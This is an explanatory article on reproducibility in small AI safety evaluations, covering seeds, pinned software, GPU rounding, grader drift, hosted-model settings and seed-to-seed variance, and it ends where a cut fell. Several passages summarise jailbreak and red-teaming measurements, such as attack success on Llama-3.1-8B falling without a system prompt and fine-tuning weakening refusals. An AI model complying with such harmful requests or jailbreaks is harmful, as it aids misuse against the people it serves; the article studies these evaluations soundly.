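# Reproducibility in small machine-learning safety studies: pinned software, fixed seeds and small test sets

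## What rerunning a study can and cannot show

A safety evaluation measures how often a machine-learning model does something its developers don't want it to do. Researchers give the model a set of test items (prompts, questions or tasks), and a person, a program or another language model grades each answer as a success or a failure. The result is a score, such as the share of harmful requests the model fulfilled. Many of these studies are small. The researchers train or prompt one model once, score it on a few dozen items, and publish the score with the code, a list of exact software versions and a random seed.

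A seed is the number that starts a pseudo-random generator, the procedure a program uses to make random choices. The seed determines the whole sequence of choices, so a program that reuses it makes the same choices again. Pinning means recording exact software versions so that other people can install the same ones. Fixing the seed and pinning the software both help someone repeat a run, which is one pass through the whole procedure (training where there is any, answering the test items, and grading) that ends in one score. They do not show whether the finding would hold with another seed, another set of test items or another machine.

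### Two things called reproducibility

Repeatability means getting the same output from the same code, data, seed and machine. Replication means getting a consistent finding with new seeds, new test items or a new implementation. Authors use "reproducibility" for both. The Association for Computing Machinery (ACM) even swapped its definitions of "reproducibility" and "replicability" in *New Changes to Badging Terminology* (2020). Under the current wording, an independent group reproduces a result when it uses the original authors' code and materials, and replicates it when it develops everything itself. A survey of definitions, *The Fundamental Principles of Reproducibility* (2020), includes one by Drummond that conflicts with ACM's: "Reproducibility requires changes; replicability avoids them." *Sources of Irreproducibility in Machine Learning* (Gundersen, Kirkpatrick and Coakley, 2023)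 calls a study reproducible if independent investigators can draw the same conclusions from its documentation, even when their outputs differ. So a reader has to check what changed between the original study and the second attempt.

Repeatability is useful but harder to achieve than it sounds. In *A Systematic Review of Reproducibility Research in Natural Language Processing*, Belz, Shimorina and colleagues (2021) collected attempts to recreate earlier language-processing systems under conditions as close as possible to the original. Of the 513 scores they could compare, 77 (15%) matched exactly, and about a quarter of the differences were larger than 5%. When a program returns the same output every time, its author can rerun a puzzling case step by step and look for the fault, a benefit that *Re-run, Repeat, Reproduce, Reuse, Replicate* (2017) stresses. A reviewer can also confirm that the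 published code produced the published number.

Rerunning a study also repeats its mistakes. If the grader counts an apology followed by full instructions as a refusal, it will do so on every rerun. More generally, *Reproducibility in Machine Learning-based Research* (Semmelrock, Ross-Hellauer and colleagues, 2024) notes that using the same code and data makes the same result more likely, but that result may still be wrong.

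### A study with 40 prompts

In an invented study, a team fine-tunes a 7B language model to refuse harmful requests. The model has seven billion parameters, the numbers that training adjusts, and fine-tuning continues its training on new examples. The team runs the fine-tuning once, with training seed 42 and pinned libraries. Before and after, it gives the model the same 40 harmful prompts and samples one answer to each at temperature 0.7. Temperature controls how much chance affects the model's choice of the next token, which is a word or piece of a word. At temperature 0, also called greedy decoding, the model always picks the most probable token. A second language model grades the answers.

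The original model complies with 12 of the 40 harmful requests and the fine-tuned model with 6, so the compliance rate (lower is safer) falls from 30% to 15%.

A set of forty prompts is small, but established safety test sets aren't large either. *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness* (2025) reports that commonly used sets contain 100 to 500 harmful prompts and concludes that the resulting noise is too high to compare systems reliably.

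The team writes that its fine-tuning halves compliance and that the result is reproducible. Calling the result reproducible is fair if it means that someone else can install the libraries, set the seeds and get 6 of 40. But the claim that fine-tuning halves compliance is about a training method and harmful requests in general, so it needs a different kind of evidence.

### What could have come out differently

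Evaluators often treat a language model as deterministic, according to *Why AI Evaluations Need Error Bars*, although sampling, hardware and the evaluation procedure all introduce variation. The invented study involved chance or an arbitrary choice at five points.

| Source of variation | Do pinned versions hold it still? | Does a fixed seed hold it still? |
|---|---|---|
| Training randomness | No | Yes, a training seed, while machine and software stay the same |
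| Choice of prompts | No, though a saved prompt file does | Only where a program drew the prompts at random from a larger pool |
| Answer sampling | No | Yes, an answer-sampling seed, for the same model on the same machine and software |
| Machine and software | The software, yes; the hardware, no | No |
| Grading | A grading program or a local model, yes; a person, no | Only the random part of a language model's verdicts |

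Fine-tuning starts from existing weights, but chance still decides the order of the training examples, which of the network's units are switched off at each step (a technique called dropout), and the starting values of any weights the team adds. Seed 42 selects one version of these choices, and how much another seed would change the results varies a lot between studies. Bouthillier, Delaunay and colleagues (2021) found in *Accounting for Variance in Machine Learning Benchmarks* that data sampling, starting weights and the choice of training settings each had a marked effect on results. Gundersen and colleagues cite an extreme case in which Pham and colleagues got test accuracies from 9% to 99% across 16 identical training runs. A light fine-tune of a 7B model is probably much steadier than that, but the invented team can't tell how steady because it trained only once.

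The result also depends on which 40 prompts were used. Somebody wrote them or picked them from a benchmark, and models refuse some requests much less often than others. Larsen (2025), in *The Instability of Safety*, sorted 876 harmful prompts by topic and found the highest compliance rate, 45.9%, on requests for copyrighted material. At that rate, ten such requests among the 40 would account for four or five compliances, and with none, the model would look a good deal safer. No software setting removes this dependence, and keeping the prompt file only ensures that the next person uses the same 40.

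Answer sampling also affects results, because at temperature 0.7 a model may refuse a request on one attempt and fulfil it on the next. Larsen gave each prompt to Qwen 2.5 7B at that temperature under five sampling seeds, and the verdict changed at least once for 20.1% of the prompts. At that rate, it would change for about eight prompts out of 40. The effect on the invented study's score would be smaller, since Larsen's grader had three labels (refuse, partial, comply) and flips in opposite directions partly cancel in a total. But total scores still vary between runs. *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* (2026) reports ten runs each of six AI agents on one fixed set of software-repair tasks, and the single-run scores varied by 2.2 to 6.0 percentage points depending on the run chosen.

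The training seed does not control how a model samples its answers, so sampling needs its own seed. But Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, calls seed-fixing "brittle" because it works only on the exact same model. Fine-tuning produces a different model, so using the same sampling seed before and after it does not make chance affect both sets of answers in the same way.

Pinning keeps the software the same between runs, but results can still vary with the hardware. Gundersen and colleagues describe an experiment in which a deterministic program gave one stable result on one graphics processor (GPU) and a different stable result on another. Results can also vary on a single machine. Larsen ran each prompt five times at temperature 0, where the seed should make no difference. All five outputs were identical for 73.4% of prompts with Llama 3.1 8B, but for only 17.6% with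 Qwen 2.5 7B. The variation probably comes from how GPUs round and order their arithmetic.

Graders vary too, and in a study this small that can matter as much as anything else. One of Larsen's two graders, the language model Claude 3.5 Haiku, gave different labels to identical Qwen answers in 3.61% of pairs. Its labels matched those of the other grader, Llama 3.1 70B, on 89.1% of the answers that both labelled. Disagreement at that rate would affect about four answers in 40, and the team's improvement is six answers. A fixed seed can make a grader label identical answers consistently on the same machine, but it can't show which of two graders is right.

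### What a fixed draw leaves out

Fixing a source of randomness means using the same draw every time. A single draw gives no information about how much other possible draws would differ from it.

*Reproducibility in Evolutionary Computation* (2021), a paper about a field whose programs search at random for good solutions, separates fixed factors from random factors. If a factor is fixed, the experimenter chose particular values and the claim holds only for those values. For a random factor, the experiment tries a sample of values to support a claim about the whole range. A seed is a random factor, because researchers usually want to know whether fine-tuning makes a model refuse more in general, not just with seed 42. According to the paper, there is therefore no point in reusing the original seeds in a replication, although they can help to check whether the original numbers are obtainable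 at all.

Suppose that a rerun of the invented study is perfect: the machine is the same, the team has also fixed the answer-sampling seed, and the grader repeats its verdicts. The rerun returns 6 of 40, and so would a thousand more like it. These reruns would show that the procedure is deterministic, but they would add no evidence about how the model would respond to a 41st prompt.

Removing randomness from a model, for instance by setting the temperature to 0, does not remove the noise that comes from the choice of questions. Wang gives the example of two models that answer the same 100 true-or-false questions, always in the same way. Model A gets 50 right and model B gets 52, and rerunning them never changes these scores. Yet for a model that is right about half the time, the number of correct answers typically shifts by about 5 from one equally good set of 100 questions to another, so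 the choice of questions could easily produce a lead of 2. Wang concludes that repeated evaluation on the same questions cannot directly measure this kind of noise. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, advises against lowering the temperature to reduce randomness, because doing so changes the behaviour under study and may turn variation between answers into variation between questions, which repetition cannot average away.

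Sometimes, though, only the particular test items matter. Wang gives the example of a driving test with published questions. Likewise, if a developer has promised a client that a model will refuse 40 specific requests, the choice of prompts adds no random variation. *Expanding the AI Evaluation Toolbox with Statistical Models* (Keller, Kwegyir-Aggrey and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes benchmark accuracy, which is performance on the fixed set of items, from generalized accuracy, which is performance on all the potential items like them. *New Report*, a summary by NIST, the US standards institute that published the work, notes that some pairs of the 22 language models analyzed may differ significantly on the fixed items but not on the wider population. The invented team wrote about harmful requests in general, so its claim is about generalized accuracy, which is more uncertain.

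### How far away the other draws lie

The standard error puts a number on that uncertainty. It is the typical distance, due to chance, between an estimate and the value it estimates. For a yes-or-no score, Miller gives the usual formula,

$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}}$$

where *p* is the observed rate and *n* is the number of test items. The formula treats the items as independent draws from a large, unseen population of similar items. For the fine-tuned model,

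$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{0.15 \times 0.85}{40}} \approx 0.056$$

or about 5.6 percentage points. For the original model, at 30%, the same calculation gives about 7.2 points.

Suppose the fine-tuned model's true compliance rate on requests of this kind were exactly 15%. It would comply with exactly 6 prompts in only about one in six fresh sets of 40. In slightly more than a quarter of sets, it would comply with either 3 or fewer (at most 7.5%) or 9 or more (at least 22.5%). Adding prompts narrows this spread slowly, because the standard error is inversely proportional to the square root of *n*. At a rate of 15%, the standard error is about 3.6 points with 100 prompts and 1.6 points with 500.

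Researchers usually report the uncertainty as a 95% confidence interval, a range calculated by a method that captures the true value in 95% of repeated studies. Any single interval either contains the true value or doesn't, so the 95% describes the method rather than the interval. A rough way to calculate the interval is to extend about two standard errors to each side of the estimate. Here that gives about 4% to 26%, though the approximation is unreliable with so few items.

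"Repeated studies" in that definition means studies with newly drawn items, so reruns on the same prompt file don't qualify. If someone pooled the thousand perfect reruns and entered them in the formula as 40,000 answers, the standard error would shrink to about 0.2 points, even though the team would know no more than before.

The 5.6 points of uncertainty cover both the choice of prompts and the randomness in sampling answers, because the formula reflects whatever varies from one item to the next. It cannot reflect the effects of what all 40 answers share, since they came from one fine-tuned model on one machine and were scored by one grader. The interval therefore describes only the model produced with seed 42, as judged by this grader, and a model produced with seed 43 might fall outside it.

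## Fixing the software, the hardware and the model version

The invented team deliberately chose its seed, prompts and grader, but its score also depends on things it mostly inherited, such as library versions, a GPU driver, a number format and the text that its software puts around each prompt. *Reproducibility is the New Copyleft* (Hatta, 2026) lists the factors that together determine how a trained model behaves, from the training code and data to the compiler versions, the driver and the design of the GPU. Software engineers call a build reproducible if anyone who starts from the same source and tools gets a bit-for-bit identical program. A small safety evaluation rarely meets that strict standard and usually doesn't need to. The people running one should still know which factors they recorded, because nobody can later rule out an unrecorded factor as the cause of a different score.

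### Packages, lockfiles and containers

Most Python projects come with a requirements file, which lists the packages the code uses. If the list has no version numbers, everyone who installs from it gets whatever is newest that day. Exact version numbers fix only the packages on the list. Those packages need other packages, and the installer picks the versions of these indirect dependencies. Two people who install the same ten pinned packages a year apart can therefore end up with different versions of the underlying numerical libraries.

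A lockfile records the exact version of every package a project depends on, directly or indirectly, and usually a hash of each one (a short code computed from a file's contents, which changes if the file changes). It doesn't cover software outside the package manager, including the operating system's libraries, the GPU driver and often the Python interpreter.

A container image bundles the code with its packages, interpreter and system libraries, so another machine can start from the same files. The GPU, its driver and the operating system kernel still come from the host machine. An image's digest, a hash of its contents, identifies it more reliably than its name, which the owner can later attach to a different image. Archiving the image is safer than archiving only the recipe for building it, because a recipe that downloads the newest version of any component can produce a different image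 later.

These measures don't cover the model unless the team adds it. Code that loads a model by name from a public repository normally fetches the current revision, and the repository's owner can change the weights, the tokenizer (which cuts text into tokens) or the prompt format without changing the name. Specifying the revision's identifier in the code keeps all three the same.

Even with identical packages, the developers of PyTorch, a library that many teams use to train and run models, promise less than a pinned version number might suggest. PyTorch's *Reproducibility* (2026) gives no guarantee of complete reproducibility across releases, across individual changes to the code or across platforms, and warns that CPU and GPU results may differ even with identical seeds. Within one release on one device, users can remove most of the variation, but it takes several steps:

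- Python, the numerical library NumPy and PyTorch have separate random generators, and each needs its own seed. So do the worker processes that load training data.
- An optional feature times several algorithms for an operation called convolution and keeps the fastest. It can choose differently on the same machine from one run to the next, so users who want repeatability should turn it off.
- A deterministic mode makes PyTorch use deterministic algorithms where they exist and stop with an error where an operation has none. These algorithms are often slower.

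PyTorch's deterministic mode has a warn-only option. With that option on, three of PyTorch's four implementations of attention (the operation that relates each token to the others) print a warning but still use nondeterministic code in the backward pass, the part of training that computes how to adjust the weights. A team that repeats its fine-tuning with the same seed and lockfile may therefore get slightly different weights. PyTorch also chooses among the four implementations while the program runs, and their results may not match bit for bit on the same input.

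### How a rounding difference becomes a different answer

Two implementations of the same formula can give different results because computers round numbers. BF16, a 16-bit number format common for language models, has 7 binary digits for the fraction. FP16 has 10, and the 32-bit format FP32 has 23. Just above 1, consecutive BF16 values are 1/128 apart, or about 0.0078.

*Give Me FP32 or Give Me Death?* (Yuan, Li and colleagues, 2025) gives an example in which 0.0016, 0.0027 and 1 are added in different orders. Adding the two small numbers first gives 0.0043, which is more than half the gap between 1 and the next representable number, so the total rounds up to about 1.0078. If 0.0016 is added to 1 first, the sum rounds back to 1, and the same happens when 0.0027 is added, so the total is 1. FP32 gives the same result for both orders.

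A language model computes many such sums before it produces a probability for each possible next token. A small error usually doesn't change which token is most probable, because one is well ahead, but it can when two are nearly tied. For one question in a study by Yuan and colleagues, "know" had a probability of 49.75% and "have" 43.91% under one setup, while under another "have" led by 46.65% to 46.64%. Under greedy decoding, the two answers therefore used different words at that point. Each chosen token becomes part of the input for the next one, so the answers continued from different texts.

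In September 2025, Horace He and others at the AI company Thinking Machines Lab measured how often the same prompt produces different outputs at temperature 0 on an ordinary setup. *Defeating Nondeterminism in LLM Inference* describes 1,000 completions of the prompt "Tell me about Richard Feynman" from Qwen3-235B, a large open model, each 1,000 tokens long. Of these, 80 were distinct, and the most common one appeared only 78 times. All 1,000 were identical for the first 102 tokens. At the 103rd, 992 went on to give Feynman's birthplace as "Queens, New York" and 8 as "New York City". Both are correct, and a grader would treat them alike. A near-tie in probability between the first word of a refusal and the first word of an answer would matter much more in a safety test.

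### Why the order of addition changes

Yuan and colleagues say that the same program on the same hardware can add its numbers in a different order each time because of thread scheduling: a GPU does many additions in parallel, and their order depends on which threads run when. Thinking Machines Lab quotes their sentence as an example of a common explanation that it considers wrong for language-model inference (running a trained model).

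Its objection starts from a simple test. Multiplying the same two matrices on a GPU 1,000 times gives results identical to the last bit, even though the GPU runs many threads and rounds constantly. Threads affect the order of additions when several processor cores add to one shared total as each finishes, which is called an atomic add. But the forward pass, which turns a prompt into token probabilities, typically contains no atomic adds.

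On this account, the order of addition depends on batch size. A server processes waiting requests together in a batch. In a large batch, each core can compute a whole sum by itself. In a small batch, some cores would sit idle, so the software splits each sum among several cores and then combines the partial totals, which changes the order of addition. The same prompt therefore gets slightly different arithmetic at busy and quiet times, and the person who sends it can't see how many other requests the server is handling.

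He and his colleagues then rewrote the relevant kernels, the small GPU programs that carry out single operations, so that the order no longer depended on batch size. With the new kernels, all 1,000 completions were identical. This is strong evidence for their explanation, despite coming from one prompt and one model, because changing the suspected cause removed the variation. The experiments by Yuan and colleagues can't settle the question because they compare different batch sizes and GPUs rather than repeating one fixed setup many times. Both groups agree that the variation comes from rounding and order. Thread order does seem to matter in training, where PyTorch's notes attribute nondeterminism in one attention implementation's backward pass to atomic operations.

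The fix slows the model down. In a test with a smaller model, Qwen-3-8B, on one GPU, generating 1,000 short answers took 26 seconds with the default software, 55 seconds with the first deterministic version and 42 seconds after an improvement to the attention kernel. Hatta reports that the developers of SGLang, another program for running language models, later reduced the overhead to about 34%.

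A team that runs its own model can control how prompts are batched. If nobody else uses the server and the script sends the same 40 prompts in the same batches, the arithmetic should repeat without special kernels. It may not repeat if the script sends prompts one at a time in one run and eight at a time in the next.

### How far the scores move

Runs that produce different texts can still get the same score. Yuan and colleagues ran four models with greedy decoding under 12 setups, which combined two types of GPU (NVIDIA's L40S and A100), two or four GPUs, and batches of 8, 16 or 32. They calculated the standard deviation of each model's 12 scores, which is the typical distance of a score from the average. Their tests included AIME'24, which has 30 competition mathematics problems, and MATH500, which has 500 problems.

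| Standard deviation across 12 setups, in percentage points | AIME'24, BF16 | AIME'24, FP16 | AIME'24, FP32 | MATH500, BF16 | MATH500, FP32 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B (reasoning model) | 9.15 | 5.74 | 0 | 1.04 | 0.12 |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B (reasoning model) | 4.60 | 6.00 | 0 | 1.59 | 0.23 |
| Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct | 1.71 | 0 | 0 | 0.83 | 0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct | 1.92 | 1.30 | 0 | 0.94 | 0.13 |

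The largest figure, 9.15 points, amounts to almost three problems on a 30-problem test. The same model in the same format varied by only about 1 point on MATH500, where each problem counts for much less. More than 90% of its BF16 answers on MATH500 still diverged at some point, against 2.2% in FP32. Many of the diverging answers must have reached the same final result, and some of the remaining gains and losses presumably cancelled out. A small test set has fewer problems across which gains and losses can cancel.

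The two reasoning models write out long working before they answer, so there are more points where two tokens nearly tie and more text that a changed token can affect. On AIME'24 the other two models varied by only about half a problem in BF16. An ordinary chat model answering 40 harmful prompts probably varies more like those two, though Yuan and colleagues tested mathematics and programming, not refusals.

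FP32 roughly doubles memory use and running time compared with BF16. As a compromise, Yuan and colleagues propose LayerCast, which stores the weights in 16 bits and converts them to 32 bits for each calculation. It used 34% less memory than full FP32, and fewer than 3.4% of answers diverged. They recommend repeated sampling with error bars for researchers with enough resources, and FP32 for those who report a single greedy run.

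Extra precision helps less at temperatures above 0. The same researchers also sampled at temperature 0.7 and averaged 64 runs on AIME'24. DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B's scores varied more between setups in FP32 (0.74 points) than in BF16 (0.37), which they attribute to the small number of problems. Sampling alone can plausibly cause variation of that size. The invented team samples at 0.7, so it would probably learn more by sampling more answers than by using higher precision. It should still record the number format, batch size and GPU count, which takes a minute.

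### The text around the prompt

Before a harmful request reaches a chat model, the software inserts it into a chat template, a fixed format with markers that show who is speaking. The software often also puts a system prompt (general instructions to the model) in front of the request. Neither the template nor the system prompt appears in a lockfile or in a paper that prints only its test items.

*Position* (Beyer, Xhonneux and colleagues, 2026), the conference version of *LLM-Safety Evaluations Lack Robustness*, measures how much such details matter. It reports how often one automated attack succeeded against Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct under several configurations that a careful researcher might have chosen.

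| Configuration | Measured success |
|---|---|
| Baseline: Meta's recommended template, strict token filter, BF16 | 77% |
| Hugging Face's default template | 85% |
| Token filter from a widely used implementation | 78% |
| Looser token filter that allows non-ASCII characters | 73% |
| Weights stored as 8-bit integers | 71% |
| No system prompt | 47% |

Each row after the baseline changes one thing. With only 100 test prompts, chance could produce most of the gaps among the first five rows, so their ranking means little. Chance is very unlikely to explain the fall to 47%. A lab that left out the system prompt would report a much safer model than a lab that included it, even though both tested the same weights. The size of the effect is specific to this attack and this model, and it might differ for plain requests like those in the invented study.

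The simplest record is the exact text the model received for each item, after the software has applied the template. It covers both the template and the system prompt, and it reveals mistakes such as a template applied twice.

### Memory limits and tools

Agents (models that work through a task in many steps with tools such as a command line) depend on even more features of the machine. They usually work inside a container, and the container's image doesn't set how much memory the host will let the container use.

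Anthropic's *Quantifying infrastructure noise in agentic coding evals* (2026) measured the effect of that limit. Anthropic ran one of its Claude models on Terminal-Bench 2.0, a set of command-line tasks, under six resource settings. Under the strictest setting, the system guaranteed each task its recommended resources but killed its container the moment it exceeded them. The loosest setting had no upper limit. From the strictest setting to the loosest, the share of tasks that failed because of infrastructure errors fell from 5.8% to 0.5%, and the agent's success rate rose by 6 percentage points.

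Success rates rose because extra resources reduced infrastructure errors and let the agent solve tasks in new ways. Up to three times the recommended resources, infrastructure errors fell to 2.1% but success rates stayed within noise, because most of the tasks that crashed would have failed anyway. Beyond that, success rose by almost 4 points while errors fell by only 1.6, as more memory allowed the agent to do things that were impossible before, such as installing large software packages. On SWE-bench, a set of software-repair problems that need less memory, five times the baseline memory raised the score by only 1.54 points. Anthropic advises benchmark authors to state both the guaranteed allocation and the limit at which the system kills a container. It also recommends being sceptical of leaderboard gaps below 3 points unless the configurations match. Anthropic replicated the main finding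 across its own models but did not rigorously test others.

If an agent runs out of memory halfway through a harmful task, a grader that checks only whether the agent finished would count the run as safe, even though the agent never refused. Researchers should therefore log infrastructure failures separately from refusals and report which items never ran. Epoch AI, a research organisation, notes that OpenAI reported results for two of its models on only 477 of the 500 problems in SWE-bench Verified because of infrastructure issues.

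Tools add their own variation. Hydari and Iqbal (2026), in *The Token Not Taken*, point out that a seed can't fix the contents of a web page, a database row or the time of day. They propose saving each tool's output and replaying it. This allows an exact rerun only while the agent takes the same actions, because a new action needs a response that nobody recorded. Scores still vary by chance on fixed tasks, and *On Randomness in Agentic Evals* reports standard deviations above 1.5 points between runs at temperature 0.

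### Models and graders behind an API

Many teams use a model through an API, an interface that lets their program send prompts to a company's servers. These teams can't pin the driver, the batch size or the kernels, and they may not learn when these change. Hydari and Iqbal conclude that setting a seed usually cannot remove variation from these sources in a managed service.

Microsoft and OpenAI don't guarantee that a fixed seed will reproduce the same answer. Microsoft, which sells access to OpenAI's models, documents the seed setting as a best-effort preview feature and says that a higher limit on answer length generally makes responses less deterministic. Responses can include a "system fingerprint", a code for the server configuration that produced them. When OpenAI (2023) introduced the fingerprint, it said it might change the numerical configuration of its servers a few times a year.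 It also warned of a small chance that answers would differ even if the seed, settings and fingerprint all matched.

These controls may also disappear. OpenAI has archived the guide that introduced the seed, *How to make your completions outputs consistent with the new seed parameter* (2023), with a notice that it may refer to outdated models or interfaces. In a forum thread, *Is the seed parameter getting deprecated?*, a user reports that OpenAI's newer Responses interface has no seed setting and that the older one marks it as deprecated. This is one user's account, but support for settings can differ from model to model, according to OpenAI's reference page for the older interface, *Create chat completion*.

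The temperature setting can be unreliable too. OpenRouter, which resells access to many models, says that Claude Opus 4.7 no longer supports temperature or two related sampling settings, and that its service ignores them. A script that asks for temperature 0 would presumably run without an error but sample at some other setting, and researchers might then report greedy decoding without realizing the mistake. Sending one prompt twenty times at temperature 0 before the study starts is a simple check. Widely varying answers suggest that the setting has no effect, though near-identical answers don't prove that it works.

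A model's name may not identify one fixed system. Some companies offer dated snapshots, such as OpenAI's gpt-4-1106-preview, alongside general names that they later reassign to newer weights. A snapshot name is the better record, but the company can still change the software that serves the model. Anthropic's *Release notes* (2026) state that text from three existing Claude models, including Opus 4.7 and Sonnet 4.6, now carries a watermark on certain platforms. On Sonnet 4.6, the watermark may be absent when a request changes the temperature from its default. Text watermarks commonly work by slightly altering the choice of tokens, so answers from before and after such a change may not be strictly comparable. Once a company withdraws a model, nobody outside the company can rerun the study.

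The same problems affect graders, where they are easier to miss. Suppose the invented team used a hosted grader, scoring the original model's answers in March and the fine-tuned model's in May. If the company updated the grader in April, part of the fall from 12 compliances to 6 could come from the grader. The team can avoid this by saving all 80 answers and grading them again in one session, with the two models' answers mixed together. If the original model's answers now get 9 compliances instead of 12, the team has found the problem. An open-weight grader on the team's own machine is easier to keep fixed, though it may be somewhat less accurate.

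### What the records are good for

Good records make it possible to attribute a change. Say another group repeats the invented study and counts 11 compliances where the original team had 6. If it used a new answer-sampling seed, chance may be the whole explanation. If it used the same one, it can work through the layers from the cheapest check to the most expensive:

1. Grade the original team's saved answers again. If the count is now 11, the grader or its instructions changed.
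2. If the count is still 6, compare the full text that the model received in the two studies. A missing system prompt will show up immediately.
3. If the texts match, compare hashes of the weights, then run the original container with the original batch size.
4. If the difference remains, try the original type of GPU, or run both setups in FP32 to see whether rounding is responsible.

Without the records, the group would have to guess. The original team can also use the same files for debugging, and a reviewer can audit the study without a GPU by reading the 40 answers and checking the grader's labels.

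A script that writes the record at the start of each run can collect nearly all of this automatically. People forget to note settings by hand, often on the day they change something. The following procedure suits a study of this size.

1. **Save the code and packages.** Commit the code, create a lockfile with hashes, build a container from it, and store both the image and its digest.
2. **Log the machine.** Record the type and number of GPUs, the driver version, the PyTorch and CUDA versions, any deterministic settings and, for agents, both memory limits. The command `python -m torch.utils.collect_env` prints most of the software and GPU details.
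3. **Identify the model.** Note the repository revision of the original weights and the tokenizer. Keep the fine-tuned weights themselves, with a hash, since repeating the training may not recreate them exactly.
4. **Log the inference settings.** These include the number format, batch size, order of the prompts, temperature, maximum answer length and every seed.
5. **Save the text sent and received.** For each item, store the complete input after templating, the complete answer, the grader's input and the grader's full response.
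6. **For anything hosted, add what the company returns.** Keep the exact model name, the date and time of each request, the settings requested, and any fingerprint or version code in the response.
7. **Test the record.** Ask a colleague to rerun the study from the files alone on the same machine, then run it once more with a different batch size or GPU. Count how many answers changed and how many of the grader's verdicts changed.

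The last step takes an afternoon for 40 prompts. If the colleague's rerun on the same machine gives 6 of 40 and the run with a different batch size gives 7, the team knows roughly how much that layer matters for its own model and prompts. The team couldn't learn this from a mathematics benchmark figure.

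## Fixing one seed, running several, and choosing among runs

The hypothetical team trained only once, with seed 42, but its claim that the fine-tuning halves compliance covers models trained with any seed. To support that claim, the team needs to train with several seeds and see how much the resulting models differ. It may then be tempted to report only the best run.

### What a training seed controls

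The training seed fixes the sequence of random numbers that a fine-tuning program uses in order. The program usually uses the first numbers to set initial weights. Many teams use LoRA (low-rank adaptation), which leaves the original weights unchanged and trains small matrices added beside them. Some of the added weights start at random values. The program then shuffles the training examples before each epoch, a full pass through the training data, which determines which examples the model sees together and which it sees last. Dropout, if the team uses it, draws on the same sequence.

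Seeds with nearby numbers don't produce similar random choices, so seed 43 is no more like seed 42 than seed 9,000 is. A seed also fixes those choices only as long as the program makes them in the same order. If a programmer adds one random operation before a shuffle, seed 42 will give a different shuffle, even though the paper reports the seed correctly.

### Why one seed can produce different models

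Fixing the seed does not control the rounding differences that arise when a GPU adds numbers in a different order. Morin and Willetts (2020), in *Non-Determinism in TensorFlow ResNets*, measured how much these differences affect training. They trained one type of image classifier 100 times on CIFAR-10, a standard set of small pictures in ten classes. Fifty runs shared one seed, and the other fifty each had a different one. The same-seed runs should have been identical, but the standard deviation of their accuracies was 74% of that for the different-seed runs. For the loss, a measure of error, the figure was 87%. With 50 runs in each group, the 74% is uncertain (the 95% interval is roughly 56% to 98% if accuracies are normally distributed), but GPU arithmetic clearly contributed substantially to the variation.

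In *Nondeterminism and Instability in Neural Network Optimization*, Summers and Dinneen (2021) trained 100 networks on CIFAR-10 for each source of randomness, holding the other sources fixed. The standard deviation in accuracy was 0.23 percentage points when only the initial weights varied, 0.25 when only the data order varied, 0.23 when only the random changes to the training images varied, and 0.22 when only the GPU library ran nondeterministically. If their effects were independent, so that their variances added, varying all four together would have given a standard deviation of about 0.47, but the measured figure was 0.26.

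Their explanation is that training is unstable, so any difference grows until the networks are about as far apart as two networks can get under that recipe. To test this, they changed a single starting weight by the smallest amount the computer can represent. In one example, the altered and original networks differed in accuracy by more than 10 points after three epochs (41.27% against 30.85%), though both ended near 90%. Across 100 such one-bit changes, the final standard deviation was 0.21, nearly as large as for completely new initial weights. A linear model, which has no hidden layers, did not show the effect.

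Two runs with the same seed make the same random choices but can therefore still produce different models. When Summers and Dinneen turned off the GPU library's nondeterminism, the seed did determine the result, but speed fell by about 15%. Fixing only some of the sources of nondeterminism barely reduces the spread in results, because any source that remains produces nearly all of it.

These were small image networks. Chang, Kuo and colleagues (2026) studied language models in *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*. They repeated the pretraining of a one-billion-parameter model twice, with the original seed and bit-identical starting weights, then gave all the copies the same safety training. The prompts that got past the reruns' refusals were barely more alike than those that got past models pretrained with different seeds.

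Fine-tuning leaves less room for this because every run starts from the same trained weights. Chang and colleagues gave each of 75 pretrained models the same safety training under two seeds, which changed only the order of the examples. Each model's two copies failed on nearly the same prompts, with an average correlation of 0.984 between their per-prompt failure rates, against 0.811 for models from different pretraining seeds. The safety-training seed still affected how often the models failed overall, accounting for 19% of the variance in that rate (interval 11% to 37%). The pretraining run accounted for 32% and the pretraining data for 49%.

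### How far the seed moves a safety score

The closest published match to the invented study is Fraser, Dawkins and colleagues' *Fine-Tuning Lowers Safety and Disrupts Evaluation Consistency* (2025). They studied the opposite effect, in which fine-tuning on harmless data weakens a model's refusals. They fine-tuned two open models, Llama-3.2-1B and Mistral-7B, on each of two general question-and-answer datasets, Dolly and Alpaca, with safety-related questions left out. They ran each combination of model and dataset with five different seeds for five epochs, saving a checkpoint (a copy of the weights) after each epoch, for a total of 100 checkpoints. Another 50 came from a variant in which Llama trained on its own answers to the same questions.

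Each checkpoint answered the 440 unsafe requests in SORRY-Bench, a safety benchmark that covers 44 kinds of risk, at temperature 0 and again at 0.7. A fine-tuned Mistral model graded the answers. The harmfulness score, also called the compliance rate, is the share of requests that a checkpoint fulfilled.

The largest gap between seeds was for Llama fine-tuned for four epochs on Dolly, which scored 0.73 with one seed and 0.82 with another, a difference of about 40 of the 440 requests. These scores were measured at temperature 0.7, so the gap combines randomness in training and in answer sampling, but scores also differed between seeds at temperature 0. When the researchers tested a single fine-tuned model five times at temperature 0.7, its scores also varied, generally by more than the original model's.

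Yet in all four combinations of model and dataset, fine-tuning raised harmfulness substantially above the original model's level, so the seed changed the size of the effect but not its direction. Smaller effects were less reliable. The Llama models were more harmful on average at temperature 0.7 than at 0, but the ranges across seeds overlapped so much that a researcher who ran only one seed could have concluded the opposite.

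The finding comes from five seeds under one recipe, and more seeds would not have shown whether it holds for a different model or dataset. When Llama was trained on its own answers to the Dolly questions, it became slightly safer after one epoch and was only slightly less safe than the original by the end. OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini became less harmful after fine-tuning on the same two datasets, possibly because OpenAI adds its own safety measures.

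Fraser and colleagues ask reviewers to weigh single runs of five different models against five runs of one model, since both require similar resources. They want a claim that one method is safer than another to include at least some estimate of the uncertainty.

### Lucky runs and better models

A gap between seeds such as 0.73 against 0.82 may reflect luck on the particular test items rather than a safer model. In *On the Variance of Neural Network Training with Respect to Test Sets*, Jordan (2023) found that such luck accounts for almost all of the spread between runs in ordinary image classification.

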